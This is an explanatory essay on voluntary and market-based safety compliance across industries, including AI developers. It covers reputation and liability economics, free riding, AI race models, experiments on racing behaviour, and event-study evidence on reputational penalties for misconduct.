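# Voluntary and market-based compliance with safety standards in AI and other industries

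## What is voluntary compliance with a safety standard?

Voluntary compliance with a safety standard means following a safety rule that no law requires a firm to follow. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, airlines, brokers and, since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all promised to do so. Governments often welcome such promises because they cost less than regulation and do not have to pass a legislature. But firms may not keep them, and this matters a good deal in AI. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods will not help much unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

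A safety standard is a written rule meant to keep a firm's activities from harming people. It can limit what a plant releases or prescribe a procedure, such as a test before a product goes on sale. Pollution rules count, and much of the best evidence on compliance comes from them. A firm complies by doing what the rule requires; endorsing it is not enough. Compliance is voluntary if the law does not require it, whatever other pressures the firm faces. World trade law makes the same distinction. The Jean Monnet Program's course materials explain that conformity with a "standard" is voluntary, while conformity with a "technical regulation" is mandatory.

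Commercial pressure can still leave a firm little choice about meeting a voluntary standard. In 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certificates under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, as Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Suppliers could legally refuse, but they stood to lose two very large customers. Governments can also make compliance mandatory by requiring a standard in regulation, for the firms it covers. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, calls its standards "strictly voluntary" but adds that public agencies often use them in regulation and purchasing. US policy encourages this. When the White House revised its guidance, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2016) reported that federal agencies must consider private standards before they write their own.

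### From a firm's own policy to a body with legal powers

The loosest arrangement is a policy that a firm writes for itself and can later change. Several AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These policies cover testing models for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each level of capability.

A trade-association code is a set of rules that an industry body asks or requires its members to follow. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had an environmental code. The best known is Responsible Care, which the chemical manufacturers' association launched in 1989. The chemical distributors' association has a stricter code. Since 1998 it has required a third-party audit (a check by an outside body) at each member's site, and it expelled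 nine companies that refused.

Firms also make pledges to governments. In 1991, under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) challenged companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by 50 per cent by the end of 1995. To join, a firm only had to send a letter promising a reduction of any size, and the agency sent back a certificate of appreciation. The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 are pledges of this type. Courts can enforce some other pledges, such as the covenants that Dutch firms have signed with the state.

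Specialist bodies write technical standards, which any firm may adopt. A typical example is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. An outside certifier visits the workplace and confirms that the firm has the required procedures in place. The standard prescribes procedures but does not set a maximum number of injuries.

The least voluntary form is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to it, so the system is voluntary mainly in the sense that the industry runs it.

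### Why firms comply, and why they may do too little

Four pressures push firms to follow such rules. One is reputation, because a firm can lose the goodwill of its customers and investors after an accident or a broken promise. Firms in the same industry also share a reputation, so one firm's accident can hurt them all. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, the public thought worse of every oil company.

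Competition can encourage or discourage voluntary compliance. Buyers who value safety may pay more for it, but a rival that skips the testing may get to market sooner.

Once enough firms adopt an industry standard, the others face pressure to adopt it too, because buyers start to expect the certificate and a firm without one has to explain why.

Community norms are the expectations of a firm's staff, its managers and their professional peers. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) describes research comparing members and non-members of Performance Track, an EPA scheme for firms that went beyond the law. One difference was that members saw environmental excellence as a larger part of their identity.

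These pressures may still not be enough. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start from the textbook result that firms would spend the right amount on safety if markets worked perfectly and both firms and customers knew exactly how dangerous each product was. They doubt that these conditions hold for AI.

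One reason firms may voluntarily invest too little in safety is that some of the harm they cause falls on third parties, people who are not their customers, staff or investors. For example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $6 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, but only $3 million of that harm would fall on the firm, through lost sales or lawsuits. The safeguard is worth having, but the firm loses $3 million by installing it. Liability law can narrow this gap by making the firm pay its victims. It works less well for disasters, because a court cannot collect more than the firm and its insurer have.

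A separate problem is that buyers who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one will not pay extra for the safe one. A passenger cannot inspect an aircraft's software, and a company that buys an AI system is not much more able to check its safety. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is a poor plan when an accident might be irreversible. Askell and colleagues add that the developer may not know how safe its product is either. Engineers find neural networks hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety without realizing it.

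Firms may also free ride, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for, such as an industry's good name, without contributing. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and each firm that spends $3 million on safety improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $10 million, shared among firms in proportion to their size. If all ten spend, each gets $10 million for its $3 million. But each firm gets back only $1 million from its own spending, so it does better by not spending, whatever the others do. If one firm instead makes up half the industry, it gets back $5 million and will spend even if nobody else does, though this does nothing to make the small firms join in. The example fits Nash's observation that trade associations adopted codes in chemicals, oil and forestry, where a few very large companies dominate.

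The argument so far assumes that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this, but they adopt the assumption as something close to a worst case, because the other motives of people in a company mostly favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

### Adopting a rule, carrying it out, having fewer accidents

A chemical distributor can have a written procedure for unloading tankers safely without its drivers following it, and the drivers can follow it without reducing spills. A scheme that checks only the paperwork will miss both problems. The distributors' association was in roughly this position. Its standard audit confirmed that a firm had its management practices in place, but a group of manufacturers wanted more and paid for a further inspection of how the distributors unloaded the trucks.

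Symbolic adoption is signing up to a standard without changing what the firm does. The difference between symbolic and substantive adoption is one of degree. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized firms, all of them participants in Responsible Care. Some had done little beyond writing down their existing practices, and others used the code mainly to advertise a good record. A third group found it a useful tool and involved their product managers and designers. The most committed firms invested heavily in it and had senior managers oversee the work.

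A firm can also follow a rule faithfully without achieving the rule's purpose, because the rule was the wrong one. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish the gap between policy and practice from the gap between means and ends, and argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the first. They expect organisations to keep reforming themselves and to divert resources from their core goals when it is hard to see whether a practice works. AI safety testing seems to be such a case, since the science of what a test proves is young.

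The choice of measure also matters for researchers. Harrison distinguishes in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* between outputs (inspections made, plans filed), outcomes (tonnes released) and impacts (damage to health or nature). Data from Canada's public pollution register show how much these measures can differ. The weight of chemicals factories released on site fell by 30 per cent between 1993 and 1998, but when Harrison and a colleague adjusted the figures for toxicity, they found a 9 per cent rise.

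Compliance with voluntary agreements often can't be measured. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, in which 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all.

### Compared with what?

Coglianese and Nash treat a scheme's effect as the number of firms that take part multiplied by how much the average participant changes. A demanding scheme can fail because too few firms join. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined.

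The second number is much harder to find, because it depends on what the participants would have done anyway. Harrison shows this with the 33/50 programme. By 1995 releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals had fallen 55 per cent from their 1988 level, and the EPA cited the programme as an example of what voluntary action could do. But the programme began in 1991, and more than a quarter of the fall came before then. Measured from 1990, the drop was 47 per cent, and part of it came from firms that never joined. Members cut releases by 55 per cent and non-members by 36 per cent, a gap of 19 points. Members accounted for a little under three fifths of the 1990 total, so their extra cuts came to about 11 per cent of that total. Harrison puts the true effect lower still, because an international treaty on the ozone layer was already phasing out two of the chemicals, which made up 27 per cent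 of the reductions after 1990.

Another reason to think 11 per cent is too high is that the firms that joined may already have been planning to cut. This problem is called self-selection. If firms that join a scheme already differ from those that don't, a simple comparison between them misleads. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih note in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to join may be correlated with the result the researcher wants to measure.

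A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. In an industry of 200 equal-sized firms, half are careful and have 10 accidents a year each, and the other half are careless and have 30 each. A new safety scheme changes nothing, but it appeals to careful firms, and 80 of them join, along with 20 careless ones.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Accidents in a year | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
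| Members | 80 | 20 | 1,400 | 14 |
| Non-members | 20 | 80 | 2,600 | 26 |

In this example, members have 46 per cent fewer accidents than non-members, but the scheme causes none of the difference. A researcher who compared careful members with careful non-members would find the same accident figure (10) for both, but outsiders cannot tell which firms are careful. Researchers therefore usually follow the same firms over time. Members here average 14 accidents both before and after joining. This method is better, but it also gives the wrong answer if the firms that join were already improving faster than the rest.

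The bias can also run the other way and make a useful scheme look harmful. Suppose the 80 careless firms join to deflect scrutiny, along with 20 careful ones, and the scheme cuts members' accidents by a fifth. Members still average 20.8 accidents, compared with 14 for non-members.

Studies of OHSAS 18001 have found selection in both directions. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified Spanish firms with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified firms had 0.586 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, more than twelve times the rate of 0.046 in the uncertified firms. They had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents, but those differences were not statistically significant. Certification was more common in dangerous sectors, so the raw comparison cannot separate the effect of the standard from the danger of the work.

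In the United States, workplaces that sought certification to a safety management standard were already safer than those that did not. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. It estimates that certification cut injury and illness cases by a further 20 per cent. The sample included roughly 300 certified establishments, according to *Prioritizing people* by BSI, which publishes the standard and has an interest in the result. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so some of the 20 per cent could still be due to, for example, a new manager who tightened safety practices and sought certification in the same year. The study is still much stronger evidence than a comparison of members with non-members,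 and it suggests that a standard made up of procedures can reduce injuries.

The same test would be hard to run on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. There are only a handful of them, and few similar companies outside that group to compare them with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited evidence that AI risk management works in the real world.

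## When does it pay a firm to keep a safety promise?

Because there is so little evidence, much of the argument about whether AI developers will keep their promises rests on economic theory, which starts with ordinary sellers. A maker of washing machines can promise good quality, deliver something cheaper and profit from the difference until its customers notice. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when such a seller would keep its promise if no court enforced it and its managers placed no value on honesty.

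Their answer is that the seller has to earn more than it could elsewhere. Under perfect competition, the price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a firm that loses all its customers loses nothing of value, and it will cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything better than the minimum quality they can check for themselves. If the price is above cost, a firm that cheats collects the high price only once, because customers leave when they find out. An honest firm keeps earning the extra profit, and it stays honest if that future profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

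Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the extra profit repays a firm for building its reputation. An earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), calculates how large this premium must be. If buyers notice bad quality after one period, the premium must equal the interest rate times the amount the firm would save by cutting quality. When the saving is $20 and the interest rate is 5 per cent a period, a premium of $1 is enough. If buyers take ten periods to notice, the premium must be about $12.60. If they have a one in ten chance of noticing in each period, it must be $10. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product.

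### A simple version of the argument

Suppose a trusted firm earns a profit of p each period above what its owners could earn elsewhere. It can save c each period by quietly cutting safety. If it does, outsiders catch it with probability q each period, and once caught it earns nothing from the next period on. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit next period.

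The future profits of an honest firm, counted from the next period, are worth p × d/(1 − d) today. Cutting safety for one period gains the firm c and gives it a probability q of losing that sum. So honesty pays if

c ≤ p × q × d/(1 − d)

A firm that cannot gain by cheating for one period cannot gain by cheating for longer, because it faces the same choice each time. With p = 10, the condition gives these limits:

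| Discount factor (d) | Chance of being caught each period (q) | Largest saving the firm will give up to stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer learns of any cheating, as in the first row. Safety is often closer to the third row. If a hidden fault causes an accident once in 50 periods and nobody inspects the plant, the firm can expect to cheat for a long time before it is caught. Inspections that raised the chance of detection from 0.02 to 0.1 would strengthen the firm's incentive to keep its promise as much as making the firm five times as profitable would.

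The last row shows a firm with a short horizon. A firm may discount the future heavily because it needs cash now, because the manager who decides will soon leave, or because the market could look completely different in three years. At d = 0.5, it will break its promise if doing so saves more than 1, even though its good name earns it 10 a period. This is a particular worry in AI because, as Askell and colleagues point out, very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a one-off encounter than a repeated one, which gives firms less reason to cooperate.

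The condition can overstate the effect of reputation because it assumes that a firm loses all its profit when outsiders catch it. Customers may not leave at all if the harm falls on somebody else. If the firm loses only a tenth of its profit, the limit in the second row falls from 9 to 0.9. Economists try to estimate such losses from share prices after accidents.

The condition also assumes that nobody ever blames an honest firm. Suppose instead that each period a careful firm has a 5 per cent chance of an accident that drives away all its customers, and a careless firm has a 10 per cent chance. The limit then falls from 9 to about 3.1, because being careful protects the firm less and its future is worth less to it anyway.

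### Disasters larger than the firm

Liability law can add to the pressure of reputation, but a court cannot take more than a firm has. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since either takes everything. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

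A hypothetical plant shows how much an owner's limited wealth can weaken the incentive to pay for safety. Each year the plant has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $800,000 a year would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected damage a year. An owner rich enough to pay for the whole accident would install it. An owner with $100 million would not, because they could lose no more than that, and the safeguard would cut their expected loss by only $500,000 a year.

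Those figures assume strict liability, under which the owner pays for any accident the plant causes. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if it failed to take due care. If a court would accept the safeguard as due care, installing it removes the owner's entire expected bill of $1 million, so the same owner will now spend the $800,000. Shavell finds that the problem is generally less severe under negligence, though a firm with very few assets will neglect safety under either rule. But the court has to determine what due care was, and in a young industry a written standard, even a voluntary one, might help it decide.

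Insurance alone does not solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004), making insurance compulsory tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it when they cannot.

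Reputational penalties are limited in the same way as liability. With d = 0.9, the future profits of the firm in the earlier example are worth 90. The firm can lose no more than that through the market, whether the accident would do damage of 100 or 100,000.

### A good name that others share

The argument so far assumes that each firm has its own reputation. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, a firm that sells poor-quality products reduces future sales for the whole industry, and quality falls. Firms that share a reputation for safety have the same incentive to free ride.

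Anyone trying to keep firms from skipping a safety measure needs to know how much a firm gains by skipping it. Suppose an industry has 20 equal firms, and a measure costs the firm that takes it 8 and saves the industry 100, shared equally. That firm gets back only 5, so it loses 3 by acting. If all 20 acted, each would gain a net 92.

A firm gains only 3 by dropping out, so a fairly small penalty would protect an agreement worth 92 to each firm. With 12 equal firms or fewer, each would get back more than the 8 it spends and would act without any agreement. Frontier AI development may be concentrated enough for this to work with cheap measures, but it is much less likely to work with something as expensive as delaying a new model for months.

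Industry bodies often struggle to impose even small penalties because a firm can leave. Club theory describes another method, which is to give firms that comply something outsiders cannot have. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the theory to voluntary environmental programmes. In economics, a club good is one that a provider can withhold from non-members and that many members can use at once without using it up. A programme's brand is a club good because only members can display it and one member's use takes nothing from the rest. In return, members must do something that benefits everybody, such as polluting less.

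In the example with 20 firms, suppose a certificate brings each member 4 in extra orders. Joining and complying now returns 5 + 4 for a cost of 8, so it pays. Joining without complying pays more, because the cheat saves 8, loses the 5 it would have got back, and keeps the certificate. The promise-keeping condition applies here too. Honest membership is worth 1 a period and cheating adds 3 to that, so if d = 0.9 and the penalty is expulsion, the scheme must have at least a one in three chance of catching a cheat in each period.

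Potoski and Prakash call these checks and penalties "swords" and list outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. But they think some lapses are unintentional. A small firm may have joined because a large customer insisted, and may lack the staff or knowledge to follow the rules. Heavier penalties would do little to help such a firm comply.

The theory has some support from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost of setting up the system and having it audited at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. They studied about 3,700 American facilities and, after trying to correct for self-selection, estimated that joining improved compliance with government regulations. Their explanation, which is a conjecture, is that the standard's reputation made joining worth the cost and outside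 audits discouraged deliberate violations.

A club also has to decide how strict to be. Strict rules make the brand more valuable but keep firms out. A larger membership makes the brand better known, but once almost every firm belongs, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models this tension formally. New members add to the public benefit but can reduce the reputational benefit to existing members. The people who run the club may also be tempted to weaken its rules after it has earned a good name, since reputations are slow to change. Potoski and Prakash think outsiders may be especially likely to suspect trade associations of this.

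### Racing to be first

In these examples a safety measure costs money. For an AI developer it can also take time, which a rival may use to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In one model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success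 as bad as a disaster.

If there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and then the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

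When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
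|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams improves safety in every case. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader with a large lead can be careful, but a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. Teams without this information can't tell when the race is close, so they don't cut safety in response.

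How safely teams act depends heavily on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know nothing about either team's capability choose complete safety even at maximum enmity. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

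The model also assumes one prize, a single choice of safety level, and no customers or regulators. Askell and colleagues question how much a company gains by being first. Latecomers can use the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit, and AI development may have no end point. They treat a race that gives the leader at least a moderate advantage as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast.

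Standard investment theory also gives firms a reason to slow down, since waiting is valuable when a mistake would be very costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of being beaten outweighs this reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, which agrees with Armstrong's result on the number of competitors. The paper also separates the incentive to race into impatience, harm to others and the contest itself. This distinction matters for policy because making a firm liable for harm to others would not make it patient.

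### Racing to be safest

Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. If customers care enough about safety, competition could even raise standards. In a "race to the top", a phrase Anthropic has used for its own strategy, one firm adopts a stricter standard, buyers or staff reward it, and its rivals have to follow.

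Suppose the delay from thorough testing costs a firm 8, but the testing brings in 12 from cautious buyers. The first firm to test gains 4. Its rivals lose orders, so they start testing too. Once they all test, the first firm no longer has an advantage, but any firm that stopped testing would lose its cautious buyers.

A race to the top only works if buyers can distinguish real testing from a claim to have tested, and if they care about the particular risk. A bank may pay extra for an AI model that will not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Competition could therefore raise safety standards for risks to the buyer and do nothing about risks to other people.

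If buyers offer too little reward, companies may still be careful because they expect their rivals to be. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make this more likely:

- Each company is confident that the other will cooperate.
- Both gain a lot if they both do.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company gains little by exploiting the other's caution.
- Both do badly if neither cooperates.

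Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 6 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers or regulators reduce the 8 to 5. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If the payoff for being the only careful company also rises from 0 to 1, that likelihood only has to be above one half.

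Openness helps here because a company that can show it is being careful gives the other more reason to be careful too. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, companies can cooperate to different degrees and it may be hard to tell whether one has kept an agreement.

### Can rivals hold each other back?

Companies that watch each other over several years can respond to each other's behavior. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

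If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, since at least one racing firm would do better by changing its own behaviour. At intermediate levels, either outcome can occur, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Patience and faster safety research favour restraint, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as full-speed development.

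Whether a risk counts as "high" depends on profits. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research moves at half the speed of racing, so that keeping pace with it would raise profits by 5 per cent a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms are better off holding back together only if that risk is at least 5 per cent a year. They would prefer racing at a risk of 4 per cent a year, which hardly anybody else would accept, because firms in the model count only their own lost profits, much like Shavell's utility.

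Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival has no later chance to reward restraint or retaliate. Transparency looks much more useful if companies expect to keep dealing with each other.

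Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add promises with explicit penalties to the race model from *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. In their main example, an unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at speed 1.5, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

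At that speed, if the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, and they behave unsafely. Above about 78 per cent, they behave safely without any rule. Between those figures, they would all do better by being safe, but copying one another leads them to be unsafe.

Punishing every unsafe developer can help in the middle range, but it also discourages developers from taking risks when the level of risk is low, and Han and colleagues regard that risk-taking as useful innovation. So they let developers choose whether to promise safety before the race. The promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and the penalty, which slows a developer down, applies only to those who break it. This makes unsafe behaviour less common in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking at low risk. Refusing to promise brings no advantage in that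 middle range, because the developers who enforce the agreement behave unsafely toward anyone who refuses. The results are similar whether a rival or an outside institution imposes the penalty.

A promise does not produce this result without an effective penalty for breaking it. In Han and colleagues' model, when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised safety and then ignored it. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might serve as a penalty, but someone would have to notice the cheating. In their model, a disaster also destroys only the careless developer's own gains. If the model included harm to bystanders, fewer risks would count as acceptable.

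People playing a similar game do respond to their rivals' choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

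The researchers had expected more caution when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the rival had just made an unsafe choice. The evidence for the effect in the title was weaker. Players who were behind tended to make more unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory analysis after their original predictions had failed, so both need to be tested again.

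*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had language models play it. The models chose more extreme strategies than people did, so they may be a poor guide to how human managers would behave. The human experiment is also limited, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

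## Do customers and investors punish unsafe firms?

Reputation keeps a firm careful only if the firm loses something when outsiders discover that it has neglected safety. Economists can estimate that loss for publicly traded companies, usually with an event study, which compares the share price just after bad news with an estimate of what the price would have been without it.

### How to measure a lost reputation

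The estimate relies on how the share moved in the past. Most shares rise and fall with the market, some more strongly than others. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, took 260 days of returns for each firm and fitted a line with two numbers. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market stands still. Beta is how many per cent the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. Then

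abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

They added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, in case the news had leaked early or investors took a day to respond.

Part of any fall in a firm's market value reflects the fines, compensation and repair costs that investors expect it to pay. Researchers subtract these costs from the fall and call the remainder the reputational loss. In principle, it measures how much investors expect the firm to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms from then on.

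Suppose a company worth $10 billion announces that one of its heaters can catch fire. Its alpha is 0 and its beta is 1.2. The market falls 1 per cent that day, so the share should have fallen 1.2 per cent, but it falls 5 per cent. The abnormal return is −3.8 per cent. The next day the market rises 0.5 per cent, so the share should have risen 0.6 per cent, but it rises 0.1 per cent, an abnormal return of −0.5 per cent. The two-day total is −4.3 per cent, a loss of about $430 million. If the company will pay a $50 million fine, $120 million to injured customers and $60 million for repairs, the remaining $200 million is the reputational loss.

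One case like this proves little. If the share price normally moves by 1.5 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons, it would typically move about 2.1 points over two days, half the fall in the example. Averaging over 40 separate cases reduces this unrelated movement to about a third of a point, so researchers collect as many cases as they can.

The other weakness is that any loss the researcher fails to subtract is counted as reputational loss, and a larger sample does not fix this. If the company's insurer raises its premium or the regulator bans a profitable product, the $200 million includes that cost.

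### Investors, customers and everyone else

Firms lose much of their market value when their false accounts are exposed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. News of a case usually comes out in stages, so they added up the falls in the firm's share price on each date when news came out. For the 384 firms with enough data, the total fall averaged 38 per cent of market value.

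If a firm's invented profits have inflated its share price, the price will drop to its proper level when the truth comes out, even if everybody still trusts the firm. Estimates of the reputational loss from false accounts must therefore subtract this correction as well as legal penalties. Karpoff and his co-authors put the correction at 24.5 per cent of the total fall in share value and legal penalties at 8.8 per cent. The other two thirds was lost reputation, more than seven times the legal penalties. The reputational loss was larger at firms that relied more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

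Some of that two thirds may come from ordinary business failure. About a third of the firms went bankrupt during the study period, and for some of them the scandal may have been the first sign that the business was already failing. The researchers tried to limit this problem by counting only the falls on days with news of the case.

For pollution, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell when companies broke environmental law, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. Firms with larger penalties also had larger falls. Investors seem to have been reacting mostly to the expected legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. The researchers had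 fines on record for only 148 of the violations, so the comparison with legal penalties rests on less than a third of the cases.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also studied newer cases, where the falls were smaller and there was still no significant reputational loss on average. The finding has therefore held up in two periods, though the check is not fully independent because Wehrly worked on both papers.

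Fraud cases and pollution cases differ in many ways besides who gets hurt. The British study by Armour and colleagues is a better test because the same authorities handled both kinds of case. It also avoids the problem of news arriving in stages, because until about 2011 British financial regulators normally said nothing in public until a case was finished, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Investors rarely sued afterwards, so the market knew the firm's legal costs on the day of the announcement. Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases from 2001 to January 2011. They dropped individuals, unlisted firms and any case where they found a leak or other confusing news, which left 40.

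| Who was harmed | Cases | Abnormal share-price change | Fine | Compensation | Change beyond the legal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | +0.43% |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

All figures are averages, expressed as a share of the firm's market value. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, and about five times the fines and compensation combined. There was no measurable loss when the victims were third parties.

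Klein and Leffler's argument explains why customers punish some kinds of misconduct more than others. A customer who learns that a bank sold other customers bad pensions has a reason to leave, but people harmed by money laundering are usually not the bank's customers, so they have no business to withdraw.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With only 14 third-party cases, the estimate of +0.24 per cent could easily be wrong by two percentage points in either direction. Seven of those cases were failures to report transactions properly, and four were lapses in checks against money laundering. These offences have no visible victims, and investors might react differently to a company that had killed people living nearby. The gap between the two groups also shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after adjusting for the size of the firm, the legal bill, the industry and the financial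 crisis, though it remains statistically significant.

Armour and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that share prices fell because firms had to give up a profitable practice. Share prices fell no further in the cases where the misconduct had clearly raised profits. The difference between the two groups also remained when they restored 40 of the 43 listed-company cases they had dropped, although the fall in the customer and investor cases was then only 1.32 per cent and was statistically significant on only one of two tests.

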